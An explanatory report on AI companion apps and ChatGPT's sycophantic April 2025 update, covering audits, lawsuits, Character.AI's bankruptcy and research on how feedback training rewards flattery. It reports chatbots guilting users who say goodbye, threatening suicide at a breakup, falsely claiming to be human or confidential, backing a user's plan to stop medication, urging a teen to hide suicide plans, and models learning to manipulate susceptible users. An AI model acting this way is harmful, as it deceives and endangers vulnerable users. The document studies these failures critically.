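eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes the safety measures that Australia's regulator required Chai to report for July to September 2025. Chai said it trained its models further on users' conversations, after filtering out harmful material, and used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalize toxic replies. It said it also used a reward model to prevent sexual and self-harm content in the models it hosted itself. Chai had used a reward model to pick engaging replies in 2023, and the same technique can evidently pick safer ones if the company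 gives it different labels. Chai reported the equivalent of 6.5 staff working on safety and moderation.

eSafety concluded that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chai's own answer was that it passed such messages to a different model, which offered "resources and de-escalation". These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the regulator ran no technical tests that could have settled the matter.

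Chai also told the regulator that it avoids sentiment analysis, software that estimates from a text whether the writer's mood is positive or negative. The company considers it unsuitable for fiction and tries to detect what the user intends instead. The objection is reasonable, since someone writing a tragedy will write many sad sentences, but avoiding the software leaves Chai with one less way to notice that a user is getting worse.

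By July 2026 the company was talking about wellbeing. PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a press release from Chai, announced a new safety system that was meant both to delight customers and to "protect the long-term wellbeing" of customers and the community. The release also describes Chai as "designed to be the most engaging social AI" and puts its revenue at over $100 million a year. It names no measure of wellbeing, so outsiders can't tell what would happen if the two aims conflicted. (Whether a company could train a chatbot on wellbeing directly is the subject of a later section.)

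### Companions that resist a goodbye

A company that wants longer conversations has an interest in what happens when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched the records of three chatbots and found that users said goodbye in 11% to 24% of conversations. Users were more likely to say goodbye after longer conversations.

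The researchers then tested six popular companion apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified the companion's answer. They counted it as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for or ignored the goodbye. In some role-play, the character grabbed the user's arm.

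PolyBuzz used such tactics in 59% of farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five was 37.4%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did. (Apple removed Talkie from its App Store in November 2026, but because of sexual content, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).)

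Of the five apps, Chai pressed users to stay least often when they said goodbye, even though it had been open about pursuing engagement. Replika, which is marketed as always being on the user's side, did so more than twice as often. A company's stated objective is evidently a poor guide to how its characters respond to a goodbye.

The audit can't show why the companions behaved like this. A company may have planned it, or training for engagement may have produced it unintentionally. Some characters may just be imitating fiction, in which lovers often beg each other not to go. Chai's 2023 chatbot had learned its style from novels, because ordinary conversation data made it bland. The category is also fairly broad. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and plenty of human friends say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone.

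Whatever its origin, the behaviour prolongs conversations. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, De Freitas and colleagues had each person chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion simply wished them a peaceful day, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Pleading ("I exist solely for you, remember?") was less effective, keeping people for 42 seconds.

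*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports similar behaviour over months of real use. It draws on interviews with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The interviewees used many products, including Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT, but none named Chai.

Their companions constantly asked follow-up questions, even when a conversation had reached a natural end. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell made her wonder whether she should. When another woman tried to break up with a Character.AI chatbot based on a mentally ill character from a book, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

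The interviews also link agreement to engagement, which Chai's paper could not do. One woman said she turned to her companion more often because it would reliably tell her she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. Another told hers that she gave up easily, and it called retreating "a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and ask for its judgement more often.

But companions also held people's attention by being disagreeable. Some acted jealous or started arguments. One woman's companion would block her when they quarrelled, and she used up her free messages trying to win it back, then had to pay for more. So a company that trains only for engagement could get a companion that flatters some users and picks fights with others, if both keep people writing.

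Chen and Hiniker describe these companions as designed to keep people using them. Their evidence shows how the products behaved towards 16 people, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships. It doesn't show what the developers intended or how common the worst cases are.

### The defence that users enjoy it

The simplest defence of Chai is that people stay because they enjoy it. Many use the app to write interactive stories, and we don't usually worry when readers can't put a novel down. Retention is also better evidence of enjoyment than minutes of use, because a cliffhanger can keep someone up for another half hour, but a person who comes back after a month probably likes something about the product. Chai's star ratings fit this view, since 84% of the ratings in the 2023 paper were the maximum of four stars, though users who rate replies may not be typical.

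Beauchamp goes further and defends companionship itself. According to VoiceRank, he compares it to children playing with dolls and argues that shutting down difficult conversations does more harm than allowing them within limits. He has a point, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss despair may leave someone feeling more alone.

The farewell experiment counts against part of this defence. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they had felt when the companion answered their goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained why they stayed longer, but enjoyment did not. Of the participants who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. In a later experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others. A company that judged such messages by minutes of use would keep them, and might lose customers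 as a result.

Still, the experiment covers only the few minutes after a goodbye, among people who were paid to meet a companion for the first time. People may well enjoy most of the time they spend on Chai. But both enjoyment and compulsion raise conversation length and retention, so we can't tell from Chai's 2023 measurements how much there was of each.

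## Character.AI, its lawsuits and its bankruptcy

Chai published the formulas it used to keep people talking. Character.AI is a better-known app of the same kind, but most of what we know about it comes from lawsuits, which the families who sued settled before the evidence could be tested at trial.

Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in November 2021 and opened the app to the public in September 2022. At Google they had built a chatbot called LaMDA, which Google declined to release, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". These details are a mother's allegations, as set out in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025).

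### Characters that users write

Anyone can make a character by typing a name, a description and a "definition", and can share it or keep it private. Users can also write a "persona" for themselves, which affects how characters treat them. The company's model writes the replies, and according to the mother's complaint, a custom character depends mostly on the company's programming and training data. Users can rate each reply from one to four stars. The rating mainly affects that character but also has some effect on the whole system.

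Role-play makes honesty harder to judge. An actor who plays a doctor isn't lying, because the audience knows it is watching a play. Much of what happens on Character.AI is honest in the same way. For example, a chatbot playing a pirate captain can claim to be human without deceiving a user who came for a pirate story.

A user who types "Are you a real person?" may be speaking a line in the story or may have begun to wonder, and the wording doesn't show which. A character's claim to be human becomes a problem when the question is sincere. The complaint alleged that many characters, if not most, insisted they were real people when users asked. The app also carries disclaimers that the characters aren't real, so the user gets two contradictory answers, one of them from the character they have been confiding in for months.

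A therapist character is harder still, because the therapist is invented but the user's depression and the pills in the bathroom cabinet are real.

Character.AI's rules forbid characters that give medical advice. Users made them anyway, and supposed mental health professionals were among the characters the app recommended most often, according to the complaint. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State and its medical board sued the company over characters that presented themselves as licensed professionals. They say one claimed to be licensed to practise in Pennsylvania.

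### The test of five therapist characters

In January 2026, two American consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, published a test of five of the most-used generic "therapist" or "psychiatrist" characters. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) describes an open-ended conversation with each character. The test user was taking an antidepressant and had doubts about it.

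The characters at first discouraged harmful steps such as stopping the medication suddenly, but in several places they became less cautious. Two eventually supported the user in coming off the drug under the chatbot's supervision and wrote a personal plan to do it. One of the two also encouraged the user to ignore the doctor's advice and follow the chatbot's.

Hengesbach and Winters also found that the characters consistently flattered and agreed with the user. One reply read, "You know your own mind better than anyone with a clipboard ever could." Another began, "I'm supposed to tell you to trust the professionals," mentioning the rule while siding with the user against it.

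Some of what the characters wrote could have been true, since antidepressants don't suit everyone and a good psychiatrist might have agreed that this one was doing more harm than good. But a psychiatrist would have assessed the patient first, while the characters relied only on the account of someone who already wanted to stop taking it.

All five characters also claimed that the conversations were confidential. "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," one said. But the company's terms allowed it to share users' data with third parties. The claim was false, and it was also what a nervous user would like to hear.

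Five conversations are enough to show that such replies happen, but too few to show how often. A user with a different problem might have received better advice. Both groups also campaign for stricter rules on chatbots. The result on confidentiality is harder to dismiss, because the question has a correct answer and every character got it wrong.

### What Megan Garcia alleged

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its founders and Google. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide that February, aged 14. The following account is hers, and the court had to treat it as true when deciding whether the case could continue.

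Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, but also to one described as a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy). He began to spend more time alone and quit his school basketball team. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the character Daenerys, with whom he felt he had fallen in love. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media.

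Garcia's complaint quotes sexual exchanges between characters and her son, Sewell. It also quotes him telling the Daenerys character that the world was cruel but he would keep living so they could be together. The character asked him to stay faithful to it and ignore other women's interest. In his last conversation, shortly before he died, he asked what it would say if he could come home to it right now, and it answered, "please do".

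That answer doesn't mention death, and it would be ordinary in a love story about a queen who misses her lover. But according to the complaint, characters had made remarks about suicide in earlier conversations. A friend who remembered those conversations would have stopped the role-play and asked Sewell what he meant. The character went along with the scene when it should have questioned it, which is close to sycophancy, although Sewell had asserted nothing for it to agree with.

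### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked the court to throw the case out. Judge Anne Conway signed her decision on 20 May 2025 and let most of it go ahead:

| What the defendants argued | What Conway decided |
|---|---|
| The right to free speech bars every claim | She wasn't ready to hold that the chatbot's output is speech |
| The app is a service, so product liability doesn't apply | It is a product as far as the claims arise from defects in the app |
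| They owed Sewell no duty of care | Garcia had alleged enough, because they released an app with foreseeable risks that they could control |
| Google didn't make or distribute the app | Garcia had alleged enough to sue Google as the maker of a component and for aiding the company |
| The court has no power over the two founders | She rejected this for the time being and let them raise it again after 90 days |
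| Their conduct was neither outrageous nor aimed at Garcia | She agreed and dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress |

Claims for failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment also survived, as did a claim under a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16. Garcia dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the suit.

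The company argued that free speech gave its users a right to receive what the characters wrote. Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once challenged a ban on sales to young men, but it still had to show that the output was speech. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the US Constitution protects. Conway answered that games are protected because they communicate ideas, and that the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together do the same.

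She relied partly on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model. She had also asked about an algorithm that shows each user "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like", which is a fair description of a sycophantic chatbot. If a company trains its characters to please each user, it is harder to argue that the replies express anything the company wants to say, although users might still have a right to read them.

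Free-speech advocates disliked the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the analysis "cursory" and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE has a point, since the same love scene in a novel would clearly be protected. But Conway left the matter open. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights her qualifier "at this stage", and a fuller record might have changed her mind.

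The argument about products depended on a distinction between an app's design and the ideas expressed in it. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who claims strict product liability must show that a product was defective, and courts don't generally count words or ideas as products. They had rejected claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* and over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida trial court had treated the taxi company Lyft's app as a product, because the plaintiff blamed the app's design for distracting a driver.

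Garcia had complained about both the app's content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and its design. She objected that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. Conway let the product claims proceed only to the extent that they were based on design. She reasoned that even if the conversations ultimately harmed Sewell, the alleged design defects had made them possible.

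The case ended before anyone had to decide whether a habit of agreeing with users is expression or design, and the answer is not obvious. A single flattering reply looks like expression, but the company chooses the training that makes flattery likely, which is more like leaving out an age check. Conway counted human mannerisms such as stuttering and "Uhm" as design, which suggests that the way a character talks can be a defect. A plaintiff could argue that constant agreement is a mannerism too. A company would reply that agreement does harm only through what the words mean, and that claims of this sort failed against games.

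The ruling on deceptive practices bears more directly on honesty. Conway allowed the claim to proceed on the characters' human-like design because Garcia had alleged that characters insisted they were real and that Sewell believed Daenerys was. The claim could not proceed on the therapist characters because Garcia had not specifically alleged that Sewell believed they had licences. This suggests that a plaintiff has to show both that a character's claim was false and that the victim took it seriously.

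### Settlements without a verdict

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida that they had settled, and the court dismissed and closed the case, as its *Order* (2026) in a later dispute over lawyers' fees confirms. The parties had 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Garcia's lawyers told Legal Newsline that there was a "comprehensive settlement in principle" of all the families' claims.

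The approvals took much longer than 90 days. Moen (*ai chatbot lawsuits*, 2026) went through the court dockets and reports that Garcia filed to dismiss her case with prejudice on 15 October 2026, so she can't bring the same claims again. The terms are not on the docket.

Two parents sued Character.AI in Texas in December 2024 on behalf of their children. One alleged that a character brought up self-harm unprompted with a 17-year-old boy, who then began to hurt himself. A chatbot also allegedly compared his parents' limits on screen time to emotional abuse that might drive someone to murder. The case was dismissed with prejudice on 21 October 2026.

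Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued in Colorado in September 2025 over the death of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, who had confided suicidal thoughts to one character and had sexual conversations with others. Moen reports that the Colorado case and one in New York also ended in October as part of the settlements.

No court decided whether Character.AI was liable for a death or an injury. Conway had ruled only that the allegations, if true, could support a case. Because of the settlements, no judge or jury examined how the company had trained its models, so we can't learn from these cases whether it rewarded agreement or how much its characters affected the children who died.

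### Kentucky, and how much of this concerns agreement

State governments were not part of the families' settlement. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026 under consumer protection and other laws, and an unredacted version of the complaint became public in October. In it, the state alleges that characters insulted users and encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting. Kentucky has not proved these allegations in court, but the alleged behavior is hard to describe as flattery.

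The consumer groups' test is the evidence about Character.AI that best fits the charge of excessive validation, because the characters endorsed a risky plan that the user already favoured. The Texas allegation about screen time also fits closely, since it describes a chatbot siding with a teenager against his parents so completely that it made them sound like abusers. Sewell's last conversation fits less well because the character was following a story.

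Many of the other allegations would stand even if every character were completely honest. Sexual role-play with a 14-year-old is wrong whether or not the character flatters him, and so is the lack of age checks and reporting tools. When Daenerys asked Sewell to stay faithful, it was making a demand. That is closer to the guilt and jealousy that other researchers have found in companion apps than to constant agreement. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) emphasized manipulation, sexual grooming and a design meant to keep children engaged.

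Some of this behavior may have a common cause. A role-play model learns to continue whatever scene it is given, so it could flatter a patient who wants to stop taking medication, return a boy's declarations of love, and be vicious when someone has written it as a bully. This is speculation, because the complaints don't show how the model produced each reply. If this is right, teaching the model to disagree more often would solve only part of the problem, because it would also have to learn when to stop role-playing.

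### What the company changed

In December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced a separate model for users under 18, with filters on their messages and the characters' replies. It also began to notify users after an hour on the app and made its disclaimers clearer. Some users complained, as Replika's users had the year before, that the characters had become too restricted and lost their personality.

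The company went much further in October 2025, announcing a ban on open-ended conversations with characters for under-18s. The ban took effect on 25 November, though teenagers could still read their old chats and make videos and images. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as calling these "extraordinary steps" and, in many respects, more conservative than those of its peers. In 2026 the company added measures to direct people who mention suicide or self-harm to support, and strengthened its monitoring of conversations.

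Ending the chats removes more risk for children than a filter would, if the company knows which users are children. It probably also hurt some of them, since teenagers who had relied on a character for months lost it within weeks. It does not protect an adult who asks a therapist character about coming off medication. The consumer groups published their findings about six weeks after the ban began and called the company's protections too little and too late.

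### The bankruptcy and the users' chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million in debt. Two years earlier, Google had agreed to a deal worth a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders. In its filing, the company blamed the high cost of developing AI entertainment, along with possible liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators. The lawsuits therefore played some part, but we can't tell whether the company would have survived without them.

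A bankrupt company sells what it owns to pay its creditors, and Character.AI held an enormous number of private conversations. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general, from 39 states and the District of Columbia, intervened in the bankruptcy. Their filing reserved the right to object later but was not yet an objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They wanted any sale to address child safety, age checks and privacy. They also wanted any buyer to honour users' opt-outs, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026).

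Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that the attorneys general quoted a therapist character's promise of privacy from the consumer groups' test. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office made a similar point two weeks later. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the office quoted a chatbot describing itself as a "safe, confidential space", while the company's privacy policy was "ambiguous" and suggested that it could sell at least some chat histories. The office said the app had 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. It asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court, and the court ordered one, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

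In November the company chose a $10 million offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm that had existed for one day, as the opening bid for the app and its data. The company tried to keep the firm's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

By then 42 attorneys general were formally opposing the sale. It covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The buyer would get the chats, users' profiles and internet addresses, and the risk scores that the company had given to users it had flagged. The states noted that the company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal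 information for monetary consideration." The $10 million deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer, as Hong (2026) also reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

The auction took place in early December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for assets that include a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says that Smirks and Pangs will keep the app running and that adults' chats will move with their accounts, so adults can carry on as before. The accounts and data of under-18s will not transfer.

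Leaving out the children's accounts meets one of the states' main objections, but perhaps not completely. The 2.1 million figure covers accounts whose holders said they were under 18. If a 14-year-old entered an adult's birthday, those chats will go to the new owner unless the company has identified the account as a child's in some other way. The sale also includes the models, which Jones argues the company may have built from data it had no right to collect. Removing an account doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

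The court still has to approve both deals, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026. If it does, the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

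## GPT-4o, the flattering update and the lawsuits

OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so it had less reason than Replika or Chai to build a chatbot that always takes the user's side, but in April 2025 it accidentally released one. It then published two accounts of what went wrong, which show in unusual detail how ordinary training can make a chatbot sycophantic.

### The update and the rollback

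GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI revised its personality every few months. OpenAI began rolling out one such revision on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it.

Users noticed almost at once. In one widely shared exchange, someone proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift, and the model called the idea genius and encouraged them to put $30,000 into it. OpenAI also found that the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. Those faults matter more to someone who has just argued with their sister than to someone with a silly business plan.

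By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days of bad advice could have reached many people.

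### What the tests missed

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Results from automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares a small share of users given the new version with everyone else. The safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but it had no way of checking whether a new model followed them.

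OpenAI asks experienced model designers to chat with each new version, and a few of them said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these doubts because the numbers were good and users had liked the model. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test found that people liked the update, and they did, so the test probably wasn't faulty. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to check the result, so a habit that users enjoyed but that was bad for them could be rewarded in training and then pass the test. Only the testers were looking at something other than whether users liked the model.

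OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let bad behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction", which should be better than instant ratings but still doesn't measure wellbeing.

### How a thumbs-up can tip the balance

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

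A simple model shows how this could happen:

total reward = primary score + λ × thumbs score

The primary score stands for everything the company already rewarded, such as accuracy and helpfulness, and λ (lambda) is the weight on users' ratings. Suppose a candid reply gets a primary score of 0.7 and a thumbs score of 0.4, and a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering reply wins when

0.5 + 0.9λ > 0.7 + 0.4λ, so when λ > 0.4.

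These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's weights are not public.

How much the chatbot changes also depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the standard penalty, training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^(lead / β), where the lead is the flattering reply's total minus the candid one's and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts out flattering people 20% of the time and β is 0.05, fully optimizing the reward gives these results:

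| Weight on thumbs (λ) | Candid total | Flattering total | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 1.02 | 1.22 | 93% |

When thumbs ratings have no weight, the primary score almost eliminates flattery. Raising their weight, λ, from 0.3 to 0.5 makes flattery about five times as common.

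In the same model, two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. At λ = 0.3, the candid reply still wins because its lead of 0.2 on the primary score exceeds the 0.15 that the flattering reply gains from better ratings. Now suppose another change, perhaps to the training data, cuts that lead to 0.1. The candid reply would still win if the thumbs had no weight, but at λ = 0.3 it would lose. A company that tested each change separately would see the candid reply win both times.

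Former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, was surprised that this was apparently the first time the company had used thumbs data as an additional reward, and thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". OpenAI's reason for wanting the data is sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a company that ignored it would miss many real mistakes. But users can give the same thumbs-down to a chatbot for getting a date wrong and for saying they were unfair to their wives.

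### Earlier evidence that approval rewards agreement

Researchers had been warning about this for more than two years. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models a short biography of an imaginary user that included the user's views, then asked a question on which people disagree. Larger models more often gave the answer the user would like. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest matched the user's view more than 90% of the time.

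In that experiment, models without RLHF behaved much like models with it, so the results didn't show that RLHF creates sycophancy. A model trained to predict text has presumably learned that people who agree tend to talk to each other. But RLHF did not remove the sycophancy, and the reward models that Perez and colleagues examined favoured sycophantic answers.

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in human ratings. They took about 15,000 pairs of replies from a public set of preference data, used a language model to label each reply with features such as "truthful" or "empathetic", and estimated how much each feature affected which reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. All else being equal, it raised a reply's chance of being preferred by roughly six percentage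 points.

Six points isn't much, and the raters also valued truth. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models preferred a convincingly written sycophantic reply to a correct one "a non-negligible fraction of the time". Those people were paid to rate chatbots. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are often judging replies about their own marriage or novel, so their ratings could well be more biased toward sycophancy.

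Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot played a therapist. Most of the simulated users gave bad ratings to harmful encouragement, but some were susceptible and rewarded it. The models learned to use clues in the conversation to tell the two groups apart. They manipulated the susceptible users and behaved well with the rest, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

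This result is worrying because a company could test such a model on thousands of typical users and see nothing unusual in the averages, while the users it harmed gave it top ratings. The experiment used small models and artificial users whose weaknesses were easy to spot, and OpenAI describes a model that flattered people in general, so we can't assume that ChatGPT learned anything similar. But the experiment does suggest that a milder version of the April update, one that flattered only the users who wanted it most, would have been much harder to catch.

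### Why training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training makes a model more inclined to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Suppose that a fraction p of the starting model's replies agree. For a small amount of optimization,

change in p ≈ (1/β) × p × (1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing replies − average reward of other replies)

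Everything before the final bracket is positive as long as the model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't, so the direction of the change depends only on the gap in average reward. If agreeing replies score even slightly higher on average, training makes the model agree more often. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) makes the change bigger.

We can check the formula with the invented numbers above. With λ = 0.5 the gap is 0.05, so the formula gives 20 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, an increase from 20% to 36%. The exact answer was 40%. The two differ because the formula holds only for small changes and this one is fairly large.

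The gap comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues also analysed how bias in people's choices between pairs of replies passes into the reward model. In experiments with existing reward models, they found that such gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every setup they tried.

The result makes sycophancy look less like one company's accident. Any model trained on human choices will learn some preference for agreement, unless something else in the reward outweighs it. The proof doesn't establish how strong that preference is in a particular product, because that depends on the raters, the subject and the other rewards. The proof is also about beliefs that a user states or implies. The same algebra would apply to praise or reassurance, but researchers would have to measure those gaps separately.

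### Users who complained and users who grieved

Many people complained about the update, even though people seem to prefer sycophantic replies. Part of the explanation is that people rate one reply at a time. A compliment is pleasant once, but it means little after the chatbot has praised ten ideas in a row, including terrible ones.

In a January 2026 analysis of Reddit discussions, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana studied users who had noticed sycophancy in chatbots. These users detected it by putting the same question to different chatbots or by checking whether a model contradicted itself. Some tried to suppress it by telling the model to play a harsher character or by wording their prompts differently. But some users valued the behaviour, particularly those who were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental illness. The researchers concluded that its effects depend on context and that developers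 shouldn't simply eliminate it.

Reddit posts show that users disagree in ways that average satisfaction hides, and that the people who most want constant support may also be the ones bad advice could harm most. The posts can't be used to estimate how many users belong to each group.

In an interview for the journalist Cleo Abram's *Huge Conversations*, recorded before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was good that ChatGPT had become less of a "yes man". But he found it heartbreaking that some users wanted the old behaviour back and told him things like "I've never had anyone in my life be supportive of me". A flattering chatbot may be a poor substitute for a friend, but someone in that position has no supportive friend to turn to instead.

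Users reacted much more strongly in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. They protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one told the company that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others regarded it as a companion that no other model could replace. Many were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice, which helped turn private disappointment into a campaign for users' rights. Because the posts came from a protest, they reflect the views of the users who cared most.

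The protesters' grief does not prove that they were attached to sycophancy. The April version lasted only a few days, and the GPT-4o that people missed in August was a different version. They praised its warmth, humour and writing style, which a model could have without agreeing with everything. GPT-5 also differed in many ways besides how often it agreed.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure probably understates users' attachment to the model, because free users couldn't choose it. Of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April 2025, 0.1% would be half a million people.

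Replika's users had reacted similarly when their companions changed, but they had signed up for a companion. After the April update, OpenAI admitted that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus". So a company can acquire some of a companion maker's responsibilities without deciding to make a companion, including the duty to take care when withdrawing one.

### Raine v. OpenAI

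Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

According to the Raines, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. They say it first encouraged him to think positively but later gave him information about methods and helped him plan. OpenAI's monitoring system allegedly flagged his messages many times without the company stepping in. Fortune (2025) reports the allegation that OpenAI put engagement and session length ahead of his safety.

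The April update can't have contributed to Adam's death, because he died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released it. The Raines object to GPT-4o before the update, including its human-like language and false empathy, which they say led users to become attached. OpenAI's admissions about the update might still help them. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in late April 2025, so it probably had none when it launched the model a year earlier. But in its post-mortems, OpenAI describes the earlier version as more balanced and doesn't concede that it was defective.

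Some of the alleged replies do look sycophantic. When Adam talked about his family, ChatGPT allegedly told him that his brother had met only the version of Adam he was allowed to see, and suggested that the chatbot understood him better. Such a reply flatters both the user and his relationship with the chatbot. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also reassured Adam that he did not owe his parents his survival.

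Excessive agreement doesn't explain one of the worst allegations. Adam reportedly told ChatGPT that he wanted his family to discover what he was planning so that someone would stop him, and it urged him to keep the plan hidden. A chatbot that simply agreed with him would have supported his wish to be found out. If the account is accurate, the model wrote as if protecting its place as his only confidant, and training it to agree less would not necessarily have fixed that.

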